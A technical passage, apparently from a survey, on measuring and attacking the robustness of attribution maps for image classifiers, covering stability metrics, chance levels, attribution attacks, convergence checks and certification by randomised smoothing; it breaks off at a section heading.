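The metrics so far compare two given maps. Sensitivity metrics also include the search for the most damaging perturbation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

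They searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next one. They allowed 200 trials per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They ran this search on 100 MNIST digits. At 224 by 224 pixels, it took too much computation to repeat for many images, so they tested only a few. In one image, of a bull mastiff, the class probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the gradient map changed drastically.

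Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that no value of the estimate is ideal in itself, and use it only to compare methods. Even that requires care, for three reasons:

- The formula does not rescale the maps, so multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the estimate by ten. Gradients are in logits per unit of pixel value and Integrated Gradients scores are in logits, so their raw estimates are not comparable.
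- Dividing by the input change favours tiny perturbations. A map change of 0.01 after an input change of 0.001 gives 10, while a map change of 1 after an input change of 0.5 gives only 2.
- For methods that draw random samples, the ratio grows without limit as the two images approach each other, because the maps still differ. This may have contributed to LIME's poor result on MNIST, which the authors attribute to its use of patches.

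Max-sensitivity with radius $r$ leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|g(x')-g(x)\|$$

With the same norm and radius $r$, max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times the local Lipschitz estimate. It also stays finite where a gradient jumps, as in ReLU networks, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can become infinite. Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity and infidelity as standard measures.

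Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity from 50 random points per image, within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, and averaged it over 50 images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is about 25/255, three times the common budget of 8/255. They state that they scaled every map to length 1. For gradients multiplied by the input, max-sensitivity was 0.56 on MNIST, 1.15 on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on ImageNet. With this scaling, a distance of 1.15 corresponds to a cosine of 0.34. Two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, yet an appendix table gives 2.32 for the same method on MNIST. At least part of that table must use a different scaling, so its values can't safely be compared with those above.

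*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* defines three relative stability metrics with the same numerator:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{g(x)-g(x')}{g(x)}\right\|_p}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon_{\min})} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

Here $x'$ ranges over slightly perturbed copies of $x$, the division inside the norm is pixel by pixel, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The metrics differ in $\Delta$:

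| Metric | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Norm of the relative change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | Norm of the relative change in a hidden layer's activations |
| Relative output stability | Norm of the change in the logits |

Despite the names, higher values mean less stable maps. The paper's tests covered three tabular datasets, with 100 inputs from each and 50 perturbations per input. SmoothGrad was the most stable method when map changes were compared with changes in activations or logits.

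Relative changes make methods with different scales comparable, but dividing pixel by pixel works poorly for images. A background pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.011 contributes a relative change of 10, while an important pixel that falls from 0.9 to 0 contributes only 1. Scores of exactly zero, which are common in Grad-CAM, make the ratio undefined, as do black pixels in relative input stability, which also divides by the input's pixel values. Dividing the norm of the whole change by the norm of the whole map would avoid both problems.

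### Tolerating small shifts

Random noise can look like a strong attack when maps are compared by top-k intersection. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) argues that such results reflect the metric more than the maps. On MNIST, random noise left a top-100 intersection of 0.75. Adding a single random pattern to every image lowered it to 0.59, not far from the 0.46 left by a deliberate attack. The effect is not general, since on photographs of flowers the single pattern left 0.93 and the attack 0.18.

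Kamath and colleagues propose locality-sensitive metrics, LENS for short, which also count near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ be all the pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$, so that each pixel in $S$ gets a window of $2w+1$ by $2w+1$ pixels. Then

$$w\text{-LENS-prec@}k = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad w\text{-LENS-recall@}k = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

In the eight-pixel example with $k = 2$ and $w = 1$, each top pixel of one map is next to a top pixel of the other, so both scores are 1, even though the top-2 intersection is 0. The LENS versions of rank correlation first replace each pixel's attribution score with the average over its window.

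The second change is to choose pixels that are more spread out. The procedure picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes the other pixels in its window, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has $k$ pixels. Kamath and colleagues call this diversity, because it stops all the top pixels from coming from one small region.

In their main example, a flower photograph after an attack on its Integrated Gradients map, the top-1,000 intersection is 0.14. Allowing matches within 5 by 5 windows raises the score to 0.40, and adding diversity raises it to 0.95. They conclude that existing metrics exaggerate fragility. However, the first step could not have lowered the score, because $N_w(S)$ always contains $S$. For the same pixels, LENS is never lower than top-k intersection, and widening the windows never lowers it.

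### The survey

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps. Participants saw a flower photograph with its original map and the map of a perturbed version, without knowing which was which. They could answer that:

- both maps explain the image well and are similar
- both explain it well but are dissimilar
- only map A explains it well
- only map B explains it well
- neither does.

The main result is that 70% of answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection, which matches 19 and 8 answers out of 27. The researchers counted an answer as agreeing with top-k intersection only if the participant preferred the original map, and counted the rest as agreeing with LENS, except for "neither", which they seem to have left out.

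This is weak evidence for LENS, because people who called the maps dissimilar were counted as agreeing with a metric that rated them as similar. Three of the four answer options counted favoured LENS, so random answering would have produced 75% agreement, more than the headline figure. Agreement was 81% for a second attacked image, even though its LENS score was only 0.52, compared with 0.93 for the first. The result for random noise is more convincing, with 94% agreement (29 of 31 answers). It fits the observation by Ghorbani and colleagues that noise changes small areas of a map but not its overall shape.

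### Chance levels

A similarity score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score that two unrelated maps would get. If the top pixels of both maps are scattered at random, the chance level of top-k intersection is $k/n$, so it rises with $k$ and falls with image size. With $k = 1{,}000$, it is 0.02 on a 224 by 224 image but 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Two sets of 1,000 pixels out of CIFAR-10's 1,024 must share at least 976, so no attack could push the score below 0.976. A tester can keep the chance level equal across datasets by using the same share of pixels, such as the top 1,000 on ImageNet and the top 20 on CIFAR-10.

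Jaccard overlap has a lower chance level than top-k intersection. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023) derives a chance Jaccard overlap of $(1-t)/(1+t)$ for random maps that keep a share $1-t$ of their pixels. For the top 20% of pixels, this is 0.11, compared with 0.20 for top-k intersection.

Kamath and colleagues report no chance levels for LENS, so the values below are new estimates based on their settings, not results from their paper. A top pixel of one map fails to match only if its window contains no top pixel of the other. For scattered pixels, this gives a chance level of about

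$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{(2w+1)^2}$$

| Dataset | Pixels | $k$ | Chance, top-k intersection | LENS window | Chance, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 0.13 | 3 × 3 | 0.7 |
| Flower | 16,384 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 5 × 5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, 227 × 227 | 51,529 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 7 × 7 | 0.6 |

On ImageNet, the 1,000 windows have 49 pixels each and, allowing for overlap, cover about 60% of the 51,529 pixels, so most randomly placed pixels count as matches.

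The top pixels of real maps tend to cluster, so their windows overlap more and the true chance level is probably lower. Attacked ImageNet maps had a LENS recall of only 0.28. The diversity step forces the chosen pixels apart, so their windows cover more of the image. If selection and matching use the same window size, the estimated chance level is 0.95 on Flower and 0.74 on ImageNet.

Two unrelated maps would therefore get the same score of 0.95 as the maps in the flower example. The paper's averages for LENS recall with diversity show the same pattern. One attack lowers the scores of the original top pixels, and the other moves the map's centre of mass.

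| Dataset | Estimated chance | Top-pixel attack | Centre-of-mass attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower, 5 × 5 windows | 0.95 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.974 |
| ImageNet, 7 × 7 windows | 0.74 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.871 |

Both attacks leave scores at or slightly below chance, so by this metric the maps from before and after an attack agree no more than unrelated maps do. Only random noise leaves scores above chance, which supports the paper's claim that noise is much less harmful than a real attack.

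Subtracting the chance level makes this easier to see. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a study of models that read DNA, corrects overlap scores in the same way as the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between clusterings:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

With this correction, unrelated maps score 0 on average, identical maps score 1, and random noise scores about 0.5 on both datasets. The Flower value is rough because the uncorrected score only ranges from 0.95 to 1, so the correction magnifies any error in the estimated chance level.

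Formulas that estimate chance overlap by assuming scattered pixels are only a first check. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) points out that a network's architecture gives its maps spatial structure even when they carry no information about the input. The study therefore scored random maps with the same pipeline as the real ones. Chance overlap with the heart's ventricle was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the image, so the same raw score would be further above chance for children than for adults.

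A simple way to measure chance similarity in a robustness test is to compare each original map with the map of a different, randomly chosen image. This accounts for clustering and for photographers' tendency to center objects. It also works for SSIM and cosine similarity, whose chance levels are hard to calculate for real maps.

### Choosing a metric

| Purpose | Suitable metric | Main precaution |
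|---|---|---|
| Comparing with published attacks | Top-k intersection | Use the same $k$ and image size |
| Checking whether a map still points to the same place | LENS without diversity, or centre-of-mass shift | Use small windows and subtract chance |
| Comparing the full order of a few features, such as LIME patches | Spearman or Kendall correlation | Correct for ties |
| Comparing the visible pattern of two heatmaps | SSIM | Rescale both maps to run from 0 to 1 |
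| Relating map changes to the size of the perturbation | Local Lipschitz estimate | Normalise the maps and fix the random seed |
| Finding the largest change within a budget | Max-sensitivity | State the norm, radius and number of samples |
| Allowing for changes in the model's output | Relative output stability | Divide by the norm of the whole map |

For a general test on images, top-k intersection and LENS with a small window work well together, as long as the tester measures the chance level for each. If the intersection is low but LENS is well above chance, the important pixels have mostly moved a short distance. If both are near chance, the new map highlights different parts of the image.

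## Searching for the perturbation that changes the map most

An attribution attack searches numerically for the worst-case perturbation. A weak attack makes a fragile method look robust, and much of the work in a worst-case test is checking that the attack is strong enough.

### The search, step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced the basic procedure. With $x'$ as the current perturbed image and $\epsilon$ as an L-infinity budget, it runs as follows:

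1. Choose an objective $J(x')$, a number that grows as the map of $x'$ moves away from the original map.
2. Take a gradient step. Compute how $J$ responds to each pixel value and move every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $J$, so $x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x'))$.
3. Project back to the budget. Clip each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original and to the valid pixel range. For an L2 budget, shrink the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ instead.
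4. Check the prediction. If the model still predicts the original class, record $x'$ and its $J$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the recorded image with the highest $J$.
6. Restart from a random point within the budget and keep the best result of all runs.

Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps of size 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, without restarts. With a budget of 8, a pixel value can reach its limit in 16 steps, so the attack has many steps left to change direction. Kamath and colleagues later used 100 steps of size 1 on ImageNet and applied the attack three times.

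The original paper has three objectives, all computed on maps of absolute scores that sum to one:

| Attack | Objective $J(x')$ | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{i \in S} g_i(x')$, where $S$ holds the $k$ highest-scored pixels of the original map | Drains importance from the original top pixels |
| Mass-centre | $\lVert C(x') - C(x)\rVert_2$, where $C$ is the map's centre of mass | Moves the importance as far as possible |
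| Targeted | $\sum_{i \in A} g_i(x')$, where $A$ is a region the attacker picks | Gathers importance in that region |

The top-k attack optimises the sum of the scores as a smooth substitute for the top-k intersection. The intersection counts pixels, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves it unchanged and provides no gradient to follow. A tester can still compute the intersection at every step and return the image with the lowest value, which takes almost no extra compute.

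The mass-centre objective measures distance from the original map, so at the original image it is zero and has no usable gradient. Starting the search from a random point within the perturbation budget avoids this problem.

### What the first attacks found

On ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues attacked simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference image. The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the top-1,000 intersection and the rank correlation by similar amounts. Both attacks lowered these measures far more than random noise with the same budget of 8, and the model's confidence barely changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, and the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes.

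The targeted attack has no average result, because each image needs its own target region. The main example is a photograph of a trailer truck, where the attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, again with a budget of 8.

For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network with 73% accuracy and measured the top-100 intersection. The attacks again beat random noise and Integrated Gradients again held up best, but the maps were more robust than on ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the number of input values. Its argument uses a model with the logit $F(x) = h(w^\top x)$, whose gradient is $w\,h'(w^\top x)$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes each score by the relative amount

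$$\frac{(w^\top\delta)\,h''(w^\top x)}{h'(w^\top x)}$$

Choosing $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries have equal absolute value, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is seven times larger for an ImageNet crop than for a CIFAR-10 image.

The example explains why raw gradients get more fragile as images grow, but not why the rescaled maps in the experiment did. In the example, the relative change is the same for every pixel, so the map gets brighter or dimmer but keeps its pattern, and rescaling it to sum to one removes the change. The pattern can change only if the network combines at least two units with different weights.

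A second analysis better explains why these attacks can change the map without changing the prediction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the class score fastest. The two were roughly perpendicular, so moving along the first has little effect on the class score.

### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

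Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. In one example the new map is an image of text stating that the explanation was manipulated. Their search minimises

$$\lVert g(x') - g^{t}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert F(x') - F(x)\rVert^2$$

where $g^t$ is the target map and $F$ is the vector of the network's outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps all the outputs close to their original values, a stricter condition than keeping the predicted class, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two.

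"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested six attribution methods on a VGG-16 network, using 100 ImageNet images for each method. The target map came from a second random image, so a photograph of a dog could end up with the map of a cat. Most searches for a perturbation took 1,500 steps. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every prediction stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the paper also manipulated maps of a CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy.

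The search has no fixed perturbation budget. It keeps the image valid and measures afterwards how similar it looks to the original. This is enough to show that manipulation is possible, but the results are not directly comparable with those of an 8/255 attack. Adding the projection step from the basic procedure would make them comparable.

The paper also explains the weakness geometrically. All the images that give a class the same logit form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If the gradient turns sharply over a short distance while the logit stays constant, the surface must bend sharply. For example, moving a distance $s$ along a circle of radius $r$ turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians. A step of 0.01 turns it by about 6 degrees if the radius is 0.1, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

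For networks with a smooth activation called softplus, Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound on gradient maps scaled to length 1:

$$\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x,x') \le \beta\, C\, d(x,x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the activation bends. Halving $\beta$ halves the upper bound. The distance along a highly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps.

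A follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), supports the explanation with experiments that reduced curvature using weight decay, softplus activations and a direct penalty on second derivatives. Each method made the maps harder to manipulate, and combining them worked best.

### Why the search stalls on ReLU networks

A gradient map is a first derivative, so using gradient ascent to find the perturbation that changes it most requires second derivatives. In a ReLU network, these are zero almost everywhere. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant, so the map changes only in jumps at the borders between pieces.

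Suppose a model takes two pixels and its logit is the larger of the two values, $F(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The gradient map is (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.50) and (0, 1) at (0.50, 0.51), although the logit is 0.51 at both points. Changing each pixel by 0.01 therefore moves all the importance from one pixel to the other. But the second derivatives are zero at both points, so a gradient search starting at the first never moves, and code that doesn't check for this would report the method as perfectly robust.

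The usual remedy is to replace ReLU during the search with

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

which follows ReLU closely but has a rounded corner. With $\beta = 10$, the map at (0.51, 0.50) becomes (0.52, 0.48), and its derivatives show that lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ shifts importance to the second pixel. Two steps of 0.005 reach (0.50, 0.51). The tester then puts ReLU back and confirms that the map has flipped.

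With a large $\beta$, softplus imitates ReLU well, but its second derivative is practically zero except very close to the corner. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ and a gap of 0.1 between the two pixels, the second derivative is about $4 \times 10^{-41}$. A small $\beta$ gives useful search directions, but the network may behave quite differently from the original. In most of their searches, Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 as the search progressed, which worked slightly better than a fixed value. For DenseNet-121 they raised it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the network's softplus maps no longer resembled its ReLU maps.

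The final evaluation has to use the original network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the activations of a trained ResNet50 with smoother ones and left them in place. The maps hardly changed under attack, but accuracy on Imagenette fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for its ten classes.

The stall is harder to notice with Integrated Gradients. Its scores contain the pixel value as a factor, so their derivatives are not all zero even in a ReLU network. The remaining derivatives reflect only that brighter pixels get larger scores, so they can't guide the search toward changing the gradients themselves. The search still perturbs the image and changes the map a little, so the attack appears to work. Running the same search with and without softplus reveals the problem.

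Many vision transformers use the smooth activation GELU and do not need a replacement at all.

### Attributing log-probabilities instead

Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid the swap by explaining a different output. They attribute the negative log-probability of the predicted class instead of its logit. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$, the gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_j p_j\,(\nabla F_c - \nabla F_j)$$

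Within one linear piece of a ReLU network the logit gradients are constant, but the probabilities still vary, so the map varies too. For the negative log-probability, the second derivatives are

$$W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where the columns of $W$ are the logit gradients. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use this matrix in a training penalty because the second derivatives of the logits are zero.

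The derivatives are no longer zero, but they describe only some of the ways an attacker could change the map. Suppose $\nabla F_{\text{cat}} - \nabla F_{\text{dog}}$ is (1, 0) and $\nabla F_{\text{cat}} - \nabla F_{\text{fox}}$ is (0, 1). With probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for fox, the map is (0.08, 0.02). If dog and fox swap probabilities, the map becomes (0.02, 0.08). The search can find changes like this one, which shift probability among the losing classes, but it still has no information about where the ReLU borders lie.

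Even using log-probabilities fails with only two classes, because the map is then always a multiple of $\nabla F_1 - \nabla F_2$. Its pattern is fixed within a linear piece, so the search stalls again once the maps are scaled to length 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues present log-probabilities as making the softplus swap unnecessary, but for a worst-case claim about a ReLU network, it would be safer to also run a softplus search on the same maps and keep the worse result.

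Their sensitivity score is the result of this search:

$$R = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\; \left\lVert \frac{g(x)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert_2} - \frac{g(x+\delta)}{\lVert g(x+\delta)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2 - \gamma\,\lVert \ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta)\rVert_2$$

- The first term is the normalised L2 distance between the two maps. It equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it is 0 for identical patterns, 1 at 60 degrees, 1.41 for perpendicular maps and 2 for opposite ones.
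- The second term penalises changes in $\ell$, the vector of log-probabilities of all classes.
- The weight $\gamma$ is 0.0001.

The penalty's weight is too small to do much to prevent a change of class. If the log-probabilities move by a distance of 10, the penalty is 0.001, while the first term can reach 2. Nothing else in the formula requires the prediction to stay the same, so a tester who reuses the score should add the prediction check from the basic procedure.

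The attack is also mild. Its L2 radius is 1 after rescaling the inputs to a standard deviation of 1. For a 224 by 224 crop with a pixel standard deviation of about 0.225, that allows a change of roughly 0.15/255 per value if spread evenly, compared with the common budget of 8/255. The search takes ten steps of size 0.01. If that size is an L2 length, the search covers at most a tenth of the radius. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores depend on the attack settings but say the trends do not. They use the score to compare training methods under identical settings, which suits it better than measuring how far a map can move.

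### Search without gradients

LIME, SHAP and RISE build their maps from many runs of the model, and a tester often can't differentiate through that process. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's predictions and the finished maps.

The algorithm starts with 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. Each copy's fitness is the difference between its map and the original map, with a minus sign if the prediction has changed. Fitter copies are more likely to become parents. Two parents swap half of their pixel values to form two children, and random changes to some values add variety. All copies stay within the budget. After 500 rounds, the search has computed about 500,000 maps for one image. With RISE at 4,000 masks per map, that would take two billion runs of the model.

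The measure of difference is $1/r$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. This works when $r$ is positive, but $1/r$ is negative for negatively correlated maps, and taking its absolute value would give a perfectly reversed map the same score as an identical one. Using $1 - r$ avoids both problems.

Huang and colleagues compared the genetic search with 500,000 random samples per image on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA face photographs. The table gives the average max-sensitivity each search found on 100 images. The scores are not normalised, so values can only be compared within a row.

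| Dataset | Radius | Max-sensitivity, genetic search | Max-sensitivity, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 36 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 328 | 39 |
| CelebA | 0.05 | 192 | 11 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest change among half a million random samples was barely an eighth of the change found by the genetic search. Yeh and colleagues' estimates, which use 50 random samples, are therefore probably far below the true maximum. The genetic search may miss the maximum too. The study compares it only with random sampling, not with a gradient attack on an attribution method that allows both.

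#### How common are misleading maps?

Finding one bad image within the radius doesn't show how often a user would meet one. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimate the share of all images within the radius that keep the prediction but whose maps have a correlation below 0.4 with the original map. That share can be far too small to measure by counting random samples.

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose the worst 10% of random samples have a correlation below 0.8. The method makes small random moves from these samples to generate new ones, rejecting any move that goes back above 0.8. If the worst 10% of the new samples lie below 0.7, then about 1% of all random samples would too. Five stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. In one test on MNIST, where misleading maps made up about 1 in 210,000 nearby images, subset simulation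 needed 15,000 samples, while plain random sampling would have needed 11 million for the same accuracy.

For normally trained models, the two measures gave very different pictures:

| Dataset | Lowest correlation found, average | Typical share of nearby images with a misleading map |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 1 in 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 1 in 120 million |
| CelebA | 0.08 | 1 in 2.4 billion |

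All three models look equally fragile in the worst case, but MNIST is the only dataset on which random noise would often mislead. The paper averages the logarithms of the shares, so one image at 1 in 3 and another at 1 in 4 quadrillion average to about 1 in 100 million, which describes neither. A separate table on ten CIFAR-10 images gives an average of 45%. Reporting the spread across images would be more useful than a single average.

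In a comparison on MNIST, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did best on both measures, and Guided Backpropagation and gradients multiplied by the input did worst. LIME and SHAP were not robust either. All the methods were about equally prone to the opposite failure, in which the prediction changes but the map stays the same.

#### One-step attacks

*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that takes much less computation and needs neither gradients nor a long search. The attack picks a second image, one that the model confidently assigns to the class it ranks second for the original. It then computes the second image's map and blends that image's highest-scored pixels faintly into the original. With a blending weight of 0.03, no pixel value can change by more than 7.7/255, which is just within the usual budget. At the paper's highest weight, 0.15, the change can reach 38/255.

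They attacked ImageNet images on a ResNet-18 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. At equal weights, the attack changed the maps more than Gaussian noise did, especially on the transformer. The blended images were slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy ones were, so a larger perturbation may explain some of the difference. The paper measures the total absolute change in unscaled maps, so a map that only became brighter would count as changed.

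*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends attribution attacks to vision-language models, which match images with text. Its attack needs only partial knowledge of the model and works across several architectures and attribution methods.

### Telling a robust method from a weak search

When a map survives an attack, either the method is robust or the search was too weak to find the damaging image. Research on attacks against predictions has repeatedly met this problem. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attack follows without removing the weakness. Many models that had seemed robust did much worse when researchers tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists three gradient-based attacks and one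 random-search attack in the set, and summarises an earlier checklist that recommends adapting attacks to the defence, using varied attacks and verifying that they have converged.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that unverified code and unequal computing budgets create false confidence, and they rank implementations of prediction attacks under identical conditions. No comparable benchmark seems to exist for attribution attacks, so testers have to assemble their own checks.

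A plot of the damage against the number of steps helps show whether the search needs to run longer. If doubling from 300 to 600 steps or adding five random restarts changes the average score noticeably, the search has not converged. In one CelebA example, the genetic search in *SAFARI* levelled off after about 300 rounds, and enlarging the population beyond 500 made little difference. The number of steps times the step size must also be large enough to cross the budget. Even a few images that the search never changed suggest vanishing second derivatives, so they are worth counting.

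**Random noise.** An attack should change the attribution map clearly more than random noise of the same size, measured in the same norm. For a fair comparison, the tester should draw as many noise samples as the attack has steps and keep the one that changes the map most. If a 300-step attack does no better than the most damaging of 300 random draws, it is not making use of its gradients.

Running the attack at several perturbation budgets can reveal a failed search. Every image allowed by a budget of 4/255 is also allowed by 8/255, so the lowest similarity an attack can reach cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured similarity rises, the search has failed at the larger budget. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, so their results can be checked for such a rise. With no limit, an attacker could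 replace the photograph with a different one of the same class, so the similarity should fall to about chance level. If it does not, either the search is broken or the attribution method returns nearly the same map for every image.

A transfer attack finds perturbations on a different model, such as one trained with smooth activations, and applies them to the model under test. If they change the attribution map more than the direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak. Perturbations can also transfer between attribution methods. Wang and colleagues attacked the plain gradient maps of a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, and the same perturbations also disrupted Integrated Gradients, though they affected smoothed methods less. Attacking a plain gradient map takes much less computation than attacking Integrated Gradients, so it is a convenient first test.

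It helps to try attacks with several objectives, because the attack that targets a metric directly is not always the strongest against it. Kamath and colleagues modified the top-k attack to lower their LENS score, which tolerates small shifts of the top pixels. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a flower dataset, the new attack reduced both top-k intersection and LENS less than the original did.

They concluded that attacking locality-sensitive metrics may require fundamentally different ideas. The new attack ended with a higher LENS score than the original attack, even though it could have chosen the same perturbations, so its search must have got stuck before minimising LENS. High LENS scores under existing attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness, since nobody has yet shown an attack that lowers LENS effectively.

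A practical response is to run all the objectives and keep the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack leaves similarities of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images, and another leaves 0.5 and 0.3. Each attack averages 0.4, but the lowest similarities for each image, 0.2 and 0.3, average 0.25, which is closer to the true worst case.

An attack on a smoothed attribution method should target the smoothed map. Averaging may remove the effect of a perturbation designed for the plain gradient, even if a different perturbation would still change the smoothed map. For SmoothGrad, each attack step should average the gradient of the objective over several noisy copies of the input. The final evaluation should use fresh noise, so that the attack cannot succeed by exploiting one particular set of random numbers.

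Dombrowski and colleagues adapted their attack to smoothed maps, running it against SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies and against maps computed with a softplus network at $\beta = 0.8$. Both kinds of smoothed map were much harder to steer towards a target than the unsmoothed ones. However, the attack ran for 1,500 steps on the unsmoothed maps for five of the six attribution methods, but for 500 or fewer on five of the six softplus versions. Smooth maps may need fewer steps, but without a convergence curve it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the smoothing and how much from the shorter search. This objection doesn't apply to the SmoothGrad result, because that attack ran for the full 1,500 steps.

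## Proving that a map cannot change much

Suppose the best available attack lowers the similarity between an image's maps before and after the attack from 1 to 0.8. The worst case could still be far lower. If a certificate guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5 for every perturbation within the budget, the worst case lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) say in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that computing the worst case exactly is likely intractable for most modern classifiers. The certificates that work on ImageNet avoid this problem by changing the attribution method. They apply to a map that combines results from many noisy copies of the image, which is easier to analyze than the original map.

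### Randomised smoothing

The main tool is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used in 2019 to certify the predictions of large image classifiers. It applies to any yes/no question about an image, such as whether a certain pixel is in the top half of the attribution map. The argument has five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the image, and ask the question about the noisy copy. Let $p$ be the share of all possible noisy copies for which the answer is yes.
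2. Shift the image by a perturbation with an L2 norm of $r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves by $r$ and keeps its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily if $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$.
3. Find the most harmful arrangement of answers. An adversary who could choose which images get a yes, while keeping the original share at $p$, would put them all on the side that the cloud moves away from. The border between yes and no is then flat and perpendicular to the shift, so only the noise along one line matters.
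4. Compute the new share of yes answers. In the worst case it is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.
5. Find when yes loses its majority. The new share stays above one half as long as $r$ is below the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $p = 0.75$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0.674 and the radius is 0.10. If the image moves by 0.05, at least 63% of the answers are still yes. If it moves by 0.10, the guaranteed share is just above 50%.

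The argument does not depend on the network's architecture or gradients. Fischer, Baader and Vechev note in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) that the function that produces the answers can be random. The method therefore also works for LIME and RISE, whose maps differ between runs.

### Certifying each pixel

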